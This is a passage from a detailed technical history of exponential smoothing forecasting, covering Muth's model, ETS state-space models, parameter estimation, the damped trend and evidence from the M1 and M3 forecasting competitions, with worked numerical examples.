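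Muth's result also shows how the best α changes with the frequency of the data. Suppose the lecture's series is monthly, and a forecaster records only the December value each year. The noise in each reading is the same, but the level now takes twelve steps between readings, so r rises from 0.04 to 0.48 and the best α from 0.18 to 0.49. The previous section's conversions, which match the speed at which the weights fall, would give 0.91. That is too high because the forecaster has only one noisy reading a year instead of twelve, and needs to average over more years to reduce the noise.

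### The best weights for a short history

Muth assumed that the series began infinitely long ago. In *On the optimality of adaptive expectations* (1995), Satchell and Timmermann derived the model's best weights for a series with a finite history. Gardner reports that they found exponentially declining weights remain surprisingly good unless r is exceptionally small.

Five observations are enough to show the difference. Suppose a forecaster knows the variances in the lecture's case but knows nothing about the level before the first observation. The first observation gets all the weight when it arrives, the second gets 0.51, and the third gets 0.35. The weight on each new observation falls to 0.19 by the tenth, close to its long-run value of 0.181. The last column of the table shows the result if the forecaster instead uses α = 0.181 from the start, with the first observation as the starting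 level.

| Observation | Best weight | Weight with α fixed at 0.181 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| 1 period older | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| 2 periods older | 19.2% | 12.1% |
| 3 periods older | 17.8% | 9.9% |
| Oldest | 17.1% | 45.0% |

The best weights are nearly equal, so the forecast is close to the plain mean. The fixed α gives the oldest observation almost half of the total weight, because that observation is also the starting level. Even so, the error variance of the fixed-α forecast for the next period is only 8 per cent higher, 34.7 against 32.1, because most of the error comes from noise that no method can forecast.

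If the level never moves, r is zero and the formula gives α = 0. A forecaster who starts from the first observation would then repeat it forever, with an error variance of 50. Using the mean of the five observations instead would reduce the error variance to 30. Satchell and Timmermann identified this exception. For a short and stable series, the choice of starting level can matter more than the shape of the weights.

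### ARIMA and the special-case argument

The other complaint was that smoothing is just a small part of ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). An ARIMA model usually describes the changes in a series instead of its values. It explains each change by earlier changes, earlier one-step errors, or both, plus a new random error. In the label ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of past values used, d is how many times the forecaster takes differences, and q is the number of past errors used. A random walk is ARIMA(0,1,0) because its changes are pure noise.

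Simple exponential smoothing corresponds to ARIMA(0,1,1). Each observation is the previous level plus an error, yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + eₜ, and the level moves by αeₜ₋₁ between one observation and the next. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from yₜ gives:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ − (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

With α = 0.5, the forecasts for the last two years of the previous section's series (20, 24, 22, 27, 25) had errors of 5 and 0.5. The formula gives a change of 0.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, which matches the fall from 27 to 25. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* states the same equivalence, with θ in place of 1 − α.

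Muth's series also has this form. In *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, Pollock differences the random walk with noise and gets wₜ + vₜ − vₜ₋₁. Consecutive changes share one noise term with opposite signs, and changes further apart share no terms. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model has the same correlation pattern, so its single error per period can replace wₜ and vₜ.

Holt's method corresponds to ARIMA(0,2,2), a model for the changes in the changes:

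yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂ = eₜ − (2 − α − αβ*)eₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₂

The multipliers (2 − α − αβ*) and (1 − α) also govern how the weights in Holt's method decline. In *On the Optimality of Adaptive Forecasting* (1964), Nerlove and Wage had already used second differences to show that a trend version of smoothing is optimal for a suitable series. The damped trend method corresponds to an ARIMA(1,1,2) model.

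These equivalences gave the linear versions of smoothing a statistical basis, but also seemed to make those versions redundant. If smoothing is a special case of ARIMA, then ARIMA should forecast at least as well. O'Reilly's *Demand Forecasting for Managers* describes this reasoning and reports that large forecasting competitions did not support it.

The flaw is that a forecaster has to choose one ARIMA model from the class, and can choose wrongly. Gardner describes a 2001 experiment in which Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process, for which simple smoothing is the right method. Hyndman then used an automatic criterion to choose among three ARIMA forms, each with and without a constant. The right form was among them, but the criterion often led to another, and the resulting forecasts had significantly larger squared errors than those from simple smoothing. The problem got worse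 when the errors were not normally distributed.

The special-case claim is also false for part of the family, since no ARIMA model matches the Holt-Winters method with seasonal factors that multiply the level. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* explains that the two classes overlap and neither contains the other, so Gardner's conclusion that the models behind smoothing form a broader class than ARIMA is too strong. Some ARIMA models are stationary, meaning that the series keeps returning to a fixed average, but no smoothing model is. After a year of unusual rainfall, for example, an ARIMA forecast can move gradually back to the average, whereas simple smoothing forecasts a flat line at the latest estimated level.

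### A model with one error

Muth's model has two random terms per period. Trend and seasonal versions need more, and researchers could not find any such model for multiplicative seasonality. In 1985, Ralph Snyder proposed a simpler form, with one random error shared by all its equations. Ord, Koehler and Snyder extended it to nonlinear methods in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models* (1995; published in a journal in 1997). They wanted a model for the multiplicative Holt-Winters method that would give reliable ranges around its forecasts.

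The derivation for simple smoothing starts from the error-correction form, ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αeₜ, where eₜ = yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. So far eₜ is only the result of a subtraction. The model treats it as a random draw, written εₜ, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of all earlier draws. Rearranging gives two equations:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

These equations can generate data. If the level is 100, α is 0.3 and the draw is 10, then the observation is 110 and the level rises to 103, so three units of the surprise are permanent and seven disappear. Muth's model draws the permanent and temporary parts of a surprise separately, while these equations always split a single draw in the same proportion. The two versions can still match. In the lecture's case, the single error has a standard deviation of 5.52, so its permanent part has a standard deviation of 0.181 × 5.52 ≈ 1,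 the same as that of Muth's w.

Holt's method works the same way, with the slope included in the forecast:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βεₜ

Here β = αβ*. With a level of 100, a slope of 2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a draw of 10 produces an observation of 112, a new level of 107 and a new slope of 3.

A model with only one error in each period is much easier to estimate. Given the starting values and the parameters, the forecaster can calculate the first error exactly from the first observation, use it to update the level and slope, and repeat this through the series. With two errors, the forecaster can't tell from a single observation how large each one was, and needs a more complicated procedure, the Kalman filter, to estimate them.

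### Additive and multiplicative errors

In the models above, a typical error has the same size whether the level is 100 or 1,000. For sales or population figures, errors often grow with the series. A multiplicative error handles this by expressing the surprise as a fraction of the forecast:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁(1 + εₜ)

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁(1 + αεₜ)

The ordinary one-step error is now ℓₜ₋₁εₜ, so the second equation still moves the level by α times that error. With the same parameters and starting values, the additive and multiplicative versions of simple smoothing therefore give identical point forecasts but different ranges around them. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error in the multiplicative version is 5 at a level of 100 and 10 at a level of 200, while in the additive version it is the same at both levels.

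In practice the point forecasts usually differ as well, because the two versions lead to different parameter estimates. An error of 10 counts the same in the additive version whatever the forecast was, but in the multiplicative version it counts for more when the forecast was low. Gardner calls it improbable that both versions would have the same parameter estimates.

### The ETS labels

In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2002), Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues extended the single-error approach to twelve smoothing methods, each with an additive and a multiplicative version. Forecasters now label these models with the abbreviation ETS followed by three symbols, for error, trend and seasonality. "A" stands for additive, "M" for multiplicative, "N" for none and "Ad" for a damped additive trend.

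| Label | Error | Trend | Seasonality | Forecasting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | Additive | None | None | Simple exponential smoothing |
| ETS(M,N,N) | Multiplicative | None | None | Simple exponential smoothing |
| ETS(A,A,N) | Additive | Additive | None | Holt's method |
| ETS(A,Ad,N) | Additive | Damped | None | Damped trend |
| ETS(M,A,M) | Multiplicative | Additive | Multiplicative | Holt-Winters with seasonal factors |

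OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* describes a version of the scheme with two types of error, three of trend and three of seasonality, which makes 18 models. Only the six without seasonality suit ordinary annual data. Models with multiplicative errors require every value to be above zero.

*Estimation and model selection*, a textbook section, uses the quarterly number of nights international visitors spent in Australia from 2005 as an example. The software chose ETS(M,A,M), with α = 0.19, β = 0.04 and γ = 0.0002. Because γ was so small, the seasonal factors hardly changed over the period. The error had a standard deviation of 0.038, so one-step forecasts were typically within about 4 per cent of the actual figure.

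The seasonal models differ slightly from Winters's original method. They update the seasonal factor by comparing the observation with the level expected before it arrived, as Holt did in his 1957 memorandum, whereas Winters used the updated level. According to Gardner, the difference is small if all three smoothing parameters are below about 0.3.

*Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) brought the results on these models together in one notation. Two packages for the statistical language R now implement its methods.

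### Estimating the parameters

With a model, a forecaster can choose the values of α and the starting level that make the observed data most probable. This probability is called the likelihood. The forecaster starts with a guess for each value, runs the smoothing recursion through the series and computes the likelihood from the one-step errors. An optimisation routine then changes the guesses and repeats the process until it can't find a higher likelihood.

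For additive errors, the likelihood depends on the errors only through the sum of their squares, S. With the best value of σ² for each trial, its logarithm is:

ln L = −(n/2) × [ln(2πS/n) + 1]

A smaller S always means a higher likelihood, so the search gives the same answer as least squares. The table shows some trials for ETS(A,N,N) on the five-value series.

| Trial α | Trial starting level | Sum of squared errors | Log-likelihood | Forecast for year 6 |
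|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20.00 | 60.6 | −13.33 | 22.79 |
| 0.5 | 20.00 | 41.3 | −12.37 | 24.75 |
| 1.0 | 20.00 | 49.0 | −12.80 | 25.00 |
| 0.5 | 21.99 | 36.0 | −12.03 | 24.81 |
| 0.2 | 23.29 | 33.8 | −11.87 | 23.86 |
| 0.0 | 23.60 | 29.2 | −11.51 | 23.60 |

In the first three rows, the starting level is fixed at 20, the first observation, and the best α is about 0.65. If the routine can also adjust the starting level, the best α drops to zero and the forecast becomes the mean of the five values. Software that requires a positive α would stop just above zero.

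With the best starting level for each, α = 0 makes the data only 1.7 times as probable as α = 0.5, so five observations are too few to choose between them with confidence.

Estimating the starting values adds more unknowns. Ord and colleagues count 17 for the Holt-Winters method on monthly data, made up of three smoothing parameters and 14 starting values. By the same count, there are seven for half-yearly data. Searching over 17 numbers was slow in 1995, so they suggested setting the starting values with Winters's simple formulas and estimating only the three smoothing parameters. Modern computers can estimate all 17 together.

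The routine also needs an estimate of σ². Ord and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by n minus the number of estimated parameters and starting values. For the last row of the table, this gives 29.2 / (5 − 2) = 9.7, compared with 5.8 if the forecaster divides by n. On a long series, the two figures would be almost equal.

The same procedure works for multiplicative errors, using relative errors. The likelihood has an extra term that depends on the forecasts, because a given range of relative errors covers a wider range of values when the forecast is higher.

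Likelihood alone is not enough to decide whether the model should have a slope, because it measures only the fit to past data, and adding a slope can never make that fit worse. On the five values, even a fixed straight line cuts the sum of squares from 29.2 to 12.3, and it forecasts 27.5 for year 6 instead of 23.6. Choosing between models therefore requires a penalty for extra parameters, such as the one in the AICc.

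### Limits on the smoothing parameters

Forecasters use two sets of limits for the search. The usual limits keep α and β* between 0 and 1, so β is between 0 and α. Each updating equation is then a true weighted average, which keeps the new level between the forecast and the observation. With α = 1.2, an observation 10 units above the forecast would put the new level 12 units above the forecast, overshooting the observation.

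The admissible limits are usually wider. They require only that the distant past have no lasting effect on the forecast. In simple smoothing, the starting level has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n observations, which shrinks towards zero whenever α is between 0 and 2. With α = 1.5, the weights on past observations are 1.5, −0.75, 0.375 and so on, which alternate in sign but die out. With α = 2.5, they are 2.5, −3.75, 5.625 and so on, which grow with age, so the oldest data would have the most influence.

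For Holt's method, the admissible region is 0 < α < 2 and 0 < β < 4 − 2α. At α = 0.5, β can be as high as 3, compared with 0.5 under the usual limits. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007) confirm in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models* that without seasonality the usual region lies entirely inside the admissible one. With additive trend and seasonality, however, some values inside the usual limits let old data keep influencing the forecasts, especially when γ is large.

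They also found that the data can never fully determine the level and seasonal terms of these models, because adding, say, 5 to the level and subtracting 5 from every seasonal term leaves all the forecasts unchanged. This matters to someone who wants to interpret the level.

An α above 1 can be the right value for annual data. Suppose a price follows a random walk from month to month, and a statistics office publishes only its yearly average. If the price rose during the year, it ended the year above the average, so the next year starts above it too. A rise in the yearly average therefore tends to continue for one more year. For averages of twelve months, the best α is about 1.26. Software usually caps α at 1, which gives the naive forecast, with an error variance about 7 per cent higher.

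Many economic series are averages of this kind. Gardner cites a 1995 study in which Rossana and Seater showed that an ARIMA(0,1,1) model often approximates economic series published at long intervals. Averaging removes most of the information about finer movements, so the simple pattern is weak evidence about the process that produced the data. The pattern may still help explain why simple smoothing was competitive in Schnaars's 1986 study of annual product sales.

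### Forecast variance

The model also provides the range around a forecast that the original method lacked. For simple smoothing, the observation h periods ahead is the current level, plus α times each error before that period, plus the full error of the period itself:

yₙ₊ₕ = ℓₙ + α(εₙ₊₁ + … + εₙ₊ₕ₋₁) + εₙ₊ₕ

The errors are independent, so their variances add up:

forecast variance = σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²]

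In the lecture's example, σ² is 30.5 and α is 0.181. The variance is 30.5 for one period ahead and 30.5 × (1 + 9 × 0.0328) = 39.5 for ten, so a 95 per cent range widens from 10.8 units on either side of the forecast to 12.3. Muth's model also gives 39.5, as the sum of 4.5 for the uncertain level, 10 for ten more steps and 25 for noise.

Many forecasters used a shortcut that multiplies the one-step standard deviation by √h. At ten periods ahead, this would give a range of 34 units on either side, nearly three times too wide. The shortcut is correct only for a random walk, where α is 1 and every error carries forward in full.

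Adding a slope makes the range widen faster. For Holt's method, the α² term for each earlier period becomes (α + jβ)², where j is the number of periods between that error and the one being forecast. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the variance five periods ahead is 3.3σ², compared with 2σ² for simple smoothing with the same α. Both formulas treat the parameters and the current level as known, which is one reason ranges from short series are too narrow in practice.

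### Is it a model or a procedure?

Gardner found only one theoretical criticism of the single-error approach. In 2000 Johnston argued that the single-error version of simple smoothing is only an estimation procedure, not a model. Snyder and colleagues replied that this version and Muth's are both special cases of a more general state-space model.

The reply works if the model allows the noise and the step in the level to be correlated. This general model becomes Muth's when the two are uncorrelated and the single-error version when they are perfectly correlated. Both versions can generate data, so both are models in the statistical sense. But Johnston had a reasonable point about what the level means. In Muth's model it is a hidden quantity that the forecaster never learns exactly, while in the single-error model it is the number that the recursion computes. Someone who wants to know the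 true state of an economy might prefer Muth's version. The choice rarely matters for forecasting, since a Muth model with a long history has a single-error equivalent with the same forecasts.

In practice, the data may follow neither model. Brown had already justified the weights without assuming a hidden level. On a long series, simple exponential smoothing gives the level that minimises the sum of squared errors when each squared error is discounted by a factor of 1 − α for every period of age. In *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) discount the likelihood instead and obtain filters and forecasts from it.

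Bernardi, Lanconelli and Lauria (2024), in *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing*, proved a limit on how wrong the smoothed level can be. They assume only that the underlying level moves by at most K per period and that the noise around it has stable statistical properties. If the noise is also uncorrelated over time with variance σ², the long-run mean squared error of the level is at most:

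σ²α/(2 − α) + K²(1 − α)²/α²

The first term is the variance of the smoothed noise, and the second is the squared lag behind a series that rises by K every period. With a noise variance of 25 and K = 1, the limit is 18.8 at α = 0.2, 8.5 at α = 0.4 and 16.7 at α = 0.8.

The best α by this measure is about 0.4, more than twice the 0.181 that is best for Muth's random walk with the same noise and a typical step of 1. A random walk's steps partly cancel out, whereas the limit has to cover a series that moves the same way every time. A forecaster who suspects a steady drift but doesn't want to estimate a slope therefore has a reason to set α higher than Muth's formula gives.

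## 1979–2005: Forecasting competitions, the damped trend and early selection rules

A statistical model shows which forecast is best if the data follow that model, but a forecaster with fifteen years of sales figures doesn't know which model the figures follow, if any. From the late 1970s, researchers tackled this problem by experiment. They collected large numbers of real series, held back the last few values of each, and checked which methods forecast those values best.

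### Simple methods against complex ones

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared statistical methods on 111 series and found simple ones at least as accurate as complex ones. Theoretical statisticians objected furiously, arguing that exponential smoothing methods were special cases of ARIMA models. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2019), in *The M4 competition*, called the finding "surprising and highly contested". According to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, in *Statistical and machine learning forecasting methods*, such tests also overturned the common belief that the model that best fit past data would forecast best.

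One person had run all the methods in 1979. After a discussion at the Royal Statistical Society, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, organised a larger test, now called the M1 competition, in which seven experts forecast with 24 methods. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reported on a third, larger competition. The table shows the number of series in each competition, using the International Institute of Forecasters' counts for M3.

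| Frequency | Series in M1 | Series in M3 | Values held back from each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 181 | 645 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 203 | 756 | 8 |
| Monthly | 617 | 1,428 | 18 |

M3 also had 174 series of other kinds, for a total of 3,003. In both competitions the series came from companies, industries, national economies and population records. The M1 forecasters chose each method's parameters using only the earlier values, usually by minimising the squared one-step errors, and then forecast all the held-back periods at once.

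The Box–Jenkins procedure was the most laborious method in M1. It requires an expert to choose an ARIMA model for each series by studying the series' plots and correlations. This took more than an hour per series, so the expert applied it to a sample of only 111 series. Most of the other methods ran automatically.

Across all the series, Makridakis and colleagues found no significant difference in average rank between simple exponential smoothing and the more elaborate methods they compared it with, including Box–Jenkins on its smaller sample. For seasonal data, they removed the seasonal pattern before smoothing and put it back afterwards. On yearly data, however, Holt's method ranked about one place better than simple smoothing on average, in a field of 21 methods, while on monthly data it ranked 0.15 of a place worse. Both differences were statistically significant.

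Yearly series often have strong trends, and simple smoothing fell further behind on them as the horizon grew. Although Box–Jenkins included a trend, it was only about as accurate as simple smoothing on yearly data, and the organisers suspected that it extended trends too far. Makridakis and Hibon later supported this suspicion in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, tracing the problem mainly to differencing, which the procedure uses to remove a trend. When they removed and extrapolated the trend by other means, similar models forecast better than those chosen by the Box–Jenkins procedure.

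In M1, simple methods did much better than sophisticated ones on data from individual companies, while sophisticated methods did best on national economic data, which are usually smoother. The organisers attributed this to noise, arguing that statistical sophistication helps less when a series is noisier. This is plausible, since a flexible model has more ways to fit noise, but company and national data also differ in other ways.

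The simple average of six methods' forecasts was more accurate overall than any of the six. The rankings also depended on the accuracy measure, as the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page notes, so calling a method the best in M1 means little without naming the measure. The competition tested only methods that extend a series from its own past. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) point out in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that the organisers had no data on causes such as prices or incomes.

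M3 included more methods and participants than the earlier competitions, particularly neural network researchers, but reached similar conclusions, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. Hyndman lists the most accurate entries by sMAPE as the Theta method and two commercial packages, ForecastPro and ForecastX. Theta is a simple method, since its forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a fixed slope added.

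### The damped trend

After M1, forecasters of yearly data faced an awkward choice between simple smoothing, which ignores growth, and Holt's method, which continues it at the same rate forever. Lewandowski's FORSYS, a proprietary system that extended trends more cautiously when the series was noisy, was the most accurate M1 entry beyond six periods ahead. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie published a much simpler method that also extended trends cautiously.

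Their damped trend adds one parameter, φ, to Holt's method. The slope shrinks by this factor at every step:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β*)φbₜ₋₁

ŷₙ₊ₕ = ℓₙ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₙ

In error-correction form, with eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁), the updates are:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + αβ*eₜ

If φ is between 0 and 1, the sum in the forecast equation approaches φ/(1 − φ) as h grows, so the forecast levels off at ℓₙ + bₙφ/(1 − φ).

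In the earlier example, Holt's method ended with a level of 25.87 and a slope of 1.11. With φ = 0.9, the forecast grows by 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.00 in the first year, 0.90 in the second and 0.81 in the third. Over five years the additions total 4.09, so the forecast is 29.96, compared with 31.42 from Holt's method. The table extends both forecasts and adds a third with stronger damping.

| Periods ahead | Holt's method (φ = 1) | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
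|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.98 | 26.87 | 26.76 |
| 5 | 31.42 | 29.96 | 28.86 |
| 10 | 36.97 | 32.38 | 29.83 |
| 20 | 48.07 | 34.65 | 30.26 |
| Long-run limit | none | 35.86 | 30.31 |

Damping hardly changes the forecast one year ahead, but twenty years ahead the choice of φ changes it by far more than all the variation in the five observations.

In the table, damping applies only to the forecasts, so that all three columns start from the same level and slope. The method also requires φ = 0.9 in the updates, which would give a final level of 25.58, a slope of 0.82 and a five-step forecast of 28.60.

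Like α, φ applies once per period. At φ = 0.9, the slope halves in about six and a half periods, which is six and a half years for annual data and six and a half months for monthly data. A monthly series would need a φ of about 0.991 to damp as much per year as an annual series does at 0.9.

The damped trend method contains several others as special cases. Setting φ to 1 gives Holt's method, and setting it to 0 gives simple smoothing. Gardner's review *Exponential Smoothing* gives this as one reason the method is reliable, since searching for the best-fitting parameters is also an indirect way to choose among the simpler methods. φ can also be above 1, but then the growth accelerates.

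The state-space version that Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues published in 2002 starts damping only at the second step ahead. This would raise the five-step forecast in the table from 29.96 to 30.42. Gardner saw no statistical reason for the change.

### Why damping helps when the slope is uncertain

Suppose the estimated slope is too high by 0.5 a year. With Holt's method, this adds 2.5 to the forecast five years ahead and 5 to the forecast ten years ahead, and the error keeps growing. With a damped trend and φ = 0.9, it adds 1.84 and 2.93 at the same horizons, and never more than 4.5.

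Damping can also bias the forecast. If the series keeps growing by 1.11 a year, the damped forecast in the table is 1.46 too low after five years and 4.59 too low after ten. Whether damping helps therefore depends on how well the forecaster knows the slope.

Five steps ahead, φ = 0.9 keeps 3.69 of the 5 units of growth that a slope of 1 would give, or 74 per cent. If the true slope b is constant and the estimate has a standard error s, the part of the expected squared error that comes from the slope is:

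Holt's method: 25s²

damped trend: 25 × (0.26²b² + 0.74²s²)

The second expression is smaller whenever s is more than about 39 per cent of b. This happens easily in short series. A straight line fitted to the five observations has a slope of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.64, about half the slope. In a long, steady series, the standard error could be only a few per cent of the slope, and damping the trend would make the forecasts worse.

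The calculation assumes that the true slope never changes. In practice, growth often slows as markets fill up or populations age, so forecasters have another reason to damp the trend, even when they know the current slope accurately.

Damping makes starting values matter less. In the five-observation example, changing the starting slope from 1 to 0 lowers Holt's forecast for year 10 by 2.40. With φ = 0.9 throughout, the same change lowers the forecast by 1.08.

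### How well it forecast

In a 1991 paper, also titled *Exponential Smoothing*, Makridakis and Hibon compared simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend on the M1 series. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, in which each error is a percentage of the actual value.

| Periods ahead | Simple smoothing | Holt's method | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
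| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 18.1 |
| 12 | 16.9 | 21.3 | 17.2 |
| 18 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 27.4 |
| Average of all horizons | 17.0 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

(The errors fall after six periods because the yearly series drop out there, and only monthly series remain after eight.)

Holt's method does well for about three periods and then becomes less accurate, as expected if many of its slopes are wrong or don't last. The damped trend is the most accurate of the three methods up to six periods ahead, which is as far as the yearly forecasts go. At longer horizons it is slightly worse than simple smoothing, so even a damped slope can be too steep for monthly data.

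Gardner reports that the damped trend's sMAPE on the 645 yearly series of the M3 competition rose from 8.0 per cent one year ahead to 24.0 per cent six years ahead. Its average was 17.2 per cent, lower than that of an automatic procedure that chose a separate ETS model for each series.

The damped trend also saved money in at least one large organisation. In 1990, Gardner simulated a US Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 stock items, using nine years of real demand. With $420 million invested in stock, the damped trend cut the average delay in filling backorders by 19 per cent, or six days, compared with simple smoothing, which the Navy was still using. Managers chose to keep the delay as it was and reduce the stock by $30 million instead. The study cost $150,000.

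Damping is the wrong choice when a trend is strong and persistent. Makridakis and Hibon also tested the three methods on 261 monthly series from the telephone company AT&T, nearly all falling steadily. With their standard settings, Holt's method had an average error of 9.1 per cent, the damped trend 10.4 per cent and simple smoothing 18.2 per cent. A forecaster who could recognise such series in advance would do better than one who always used a damped trend.

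### The variance rule

In 1988 Gardner and McKenzie proposed a simple way to choose an exponential smoothing method. The forecaster calculates the variance of the original series, of its changes from one period to the next, and of the changes in those changes. Whichever of the three has the smallest variance determines the method.

| Version with the smallest variance | Method |
|---|---|
| Original values | Simple smoothing |
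| Changes | Damped trend |
| Changes in the changes | Holt's method |

For seasonal data, the forecaster also tries subtracting the value from the same season a year earlier, and the same logic leads to seasonal versions of the three methods.

The rule works because differencing removes a trend but amplifies noise. If a series is pure noise around a fixed level, its changes have twice the variance of its values, since each change contains the noise of two periods. If the level wanders widely, the values spread out over time while the changes stay small. The damped trend is in the middle row because its ARIMA equivalent uses one round of differencing. Simple smoothing's equivalent does too, but Gardner and McKenzie preferred the damped trend as more robust.

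For the series 20, 24, 22, 27, 25, the variance of the original values is 7.3. The changes from one value to the next are 4, −2, 5 and −2, with a variance of 14.3. The differences between successive changes are −6, 7 and −7, with a variance of 61. The original values have the lowest variance, so the rule selects simple smoothing, although the series might well be rising.

The rule often misses trends in short series. If the data are a straight line plus independent noise, the yearly changes have a smaller variance than the data, on average, only when the yearly slope is more than √(12/(n(n − 1))) times the standard deviation of the noise, where n is the number of observations. That multiple is 0.77 for five observations, 0.24 for fifteen and 0.12 for thirty, so a trend that the rule would detect in thirty years of data can be far too weak to detect in five. The rule can also miss trends in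 longer series. Gardner cites a 2003 study in which Taylor applied it to the monthly M3 series and found that it classified some clearly trending ones as trendless because they were so noisy.

Gardner and McKenzie designed their rule mainly to avoid fitting a damped trend where a simpler method would do as well, and less to improve accuracy. On the M1 data, the rule led to a simpler method about 40 per cent of the time, and the forecasts were slightly more accurate than those from fitting a damped trend to every series.

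### Ninety-nine rules

In 1992 Collopy and Armstrong published a more ambitious system, called rule-based forecasting, which was meant to copy what experts do and drew on a study of how five of them worked. Its 99 rules set the weight of each of four forecasts, using 18 features of the series and knowledge of the subject. The forecasts came from the naive method, a straight line fitted to the whole series, Brown's double smoothing and Holt's method. A person had to identify many of the features, so in 1996 Vokurka and colleagues built a fully automatic version with a different set of methods.

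Both teams tested their systems on 126 annual series from M1 and concluded that the systems were more accurate than various alternatives. Neither team included the obvious benchmark, a damped trend applied to every series without selection. Gardner added it in 1999 and found it more accurate than either system at every horizon.

Gardner helped invent the damped trend and so had an interest in the result, but the comparison used the same public data as the original tests. The result doesn't show that rules can't work, because the original system didn't include the damped trend among its four methods, and a later version did better. Adya and colleagues cut the rules to 64 and dropped Brown's method. In M3, their system was slightly more accurate than the damped trend used alone, without rules, on yearly data and about as accurate on quarterly and monthly data.

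### When the selection procedures disagree

Schnaars's 1986 study covered annual product sales, a narrower and more practical case than the large mixed collections that provide most of the evidence so far. It included simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend, and Gardner cites it for the good results of simple smoothing. This seems at odds with M1, where Holt's method had a better average rank than simple smoothing on yearly series. However, product sales are noisier than most national statistics, and simple methods also did better on company data in M1.

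In 1996 Tashman and Kruk used 103 of these short annual series and 29 quarterly and monthly series from the M2 competition to compare three ways of choosing a method. They tested the variance rule, a condensed version of rule-based forecasting, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances a model's fit against its number of parameters.

For many series, the three procedures selected different methods. The variance rule and rule-based forecasting led to similar accuracy, and both did better than the BIC. But none of the three reliably identified when a damped trend or simple smoothing was appropriate. The damped trend did better on series with strong trends than on those for which a procedure had selected it.

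This is a serious problem for anyone with a short annual series. If three reasonable procedures often choose different methods for the same data, either at least two of them are often wrong about which method is best, or the methods are so close that the choice hardly matters. In both cases, a procedure's recommendation is weak evidence about the series.

A 2000 study by Meade helps explain why selection looks better in theory than in practice. Meade used features such as the number of observations, the share of outliers and the consistency of the trend to predict which method would forecast a series best. On series simulated from one of the candidate methods, the procedure consistently found the best method. On the real M1 series, its choices ranked only second by average performance and fifth by median. Real series aren't generated by any of the candidate methods, and their behaviour can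 change after the forecaster has chosen one.

In a 2001 commentary on M3, Fildes concluded that the damped trend is hard to beat when a forecaster must use one method for a whole collection of series. Choosing a method for each series might do better, but it wasn't clear how to choose. Gardner agreed in 2005 and called the research on individual selection inconclusive.

### Starting values and the measure of fit

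Before running any of these methods, a forecaster must also choose starting values and a loss function, the measure of error that fitting minimises. In their 1991 paper, Makridakis and Hibon tested whether these choices affect accuracy, using all 1,001 series from M1.

They tried up to seven sets of starting values. One came from a straight line fitted to the whole series (or from the mean, for simple smoothing). Another came from backcasting, which runs the method backwards through the data and uses its final estimates as the starting values. They also set the values from the first third of the data, took them directly from the first few observations, or set some or all of them to zero. They combined these with five loss functions, including the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and the median percentage error.

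Whatever the combination, the average error on the held-back data stayed between 16.7 and 17.1 per cent for simple smoothing and between 16.7 and 17.7 per cent for the damped trend. A separate analysis of the damped trend on 165 yearly series also found no significant differences. The paper concluded that the usual practice, a least-squares start and a squared-error loss, was good enough.

Holt's method was the exception. With the squared-error loss, its average error ranged from 18.7 to 22.8 per cent depending on the starting values, with the large differences at horizons beyond six periods. The median loss was also clearly worse than the other loss functions for this method, with average errors of up to 30.5 per cent.

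Gardner suggested that the choice of starting values usually makes little difference because the smoothing parameters compensate for it. If the starting level is poor, fitting can produce a larger α, which makes the influence of that level fade sooner.

The authors checked their results on the AT&T series, where the agreement was weaker than their summary suggests. Starting both the level and the slope at zero roughly doubled the error of Holt's method, from 9.1 to about 19 per cent, and raised that of the damped trend from 10.4 to 18.1 per cent. On the M1 series, the same start had given Holt's method its lowest average error.

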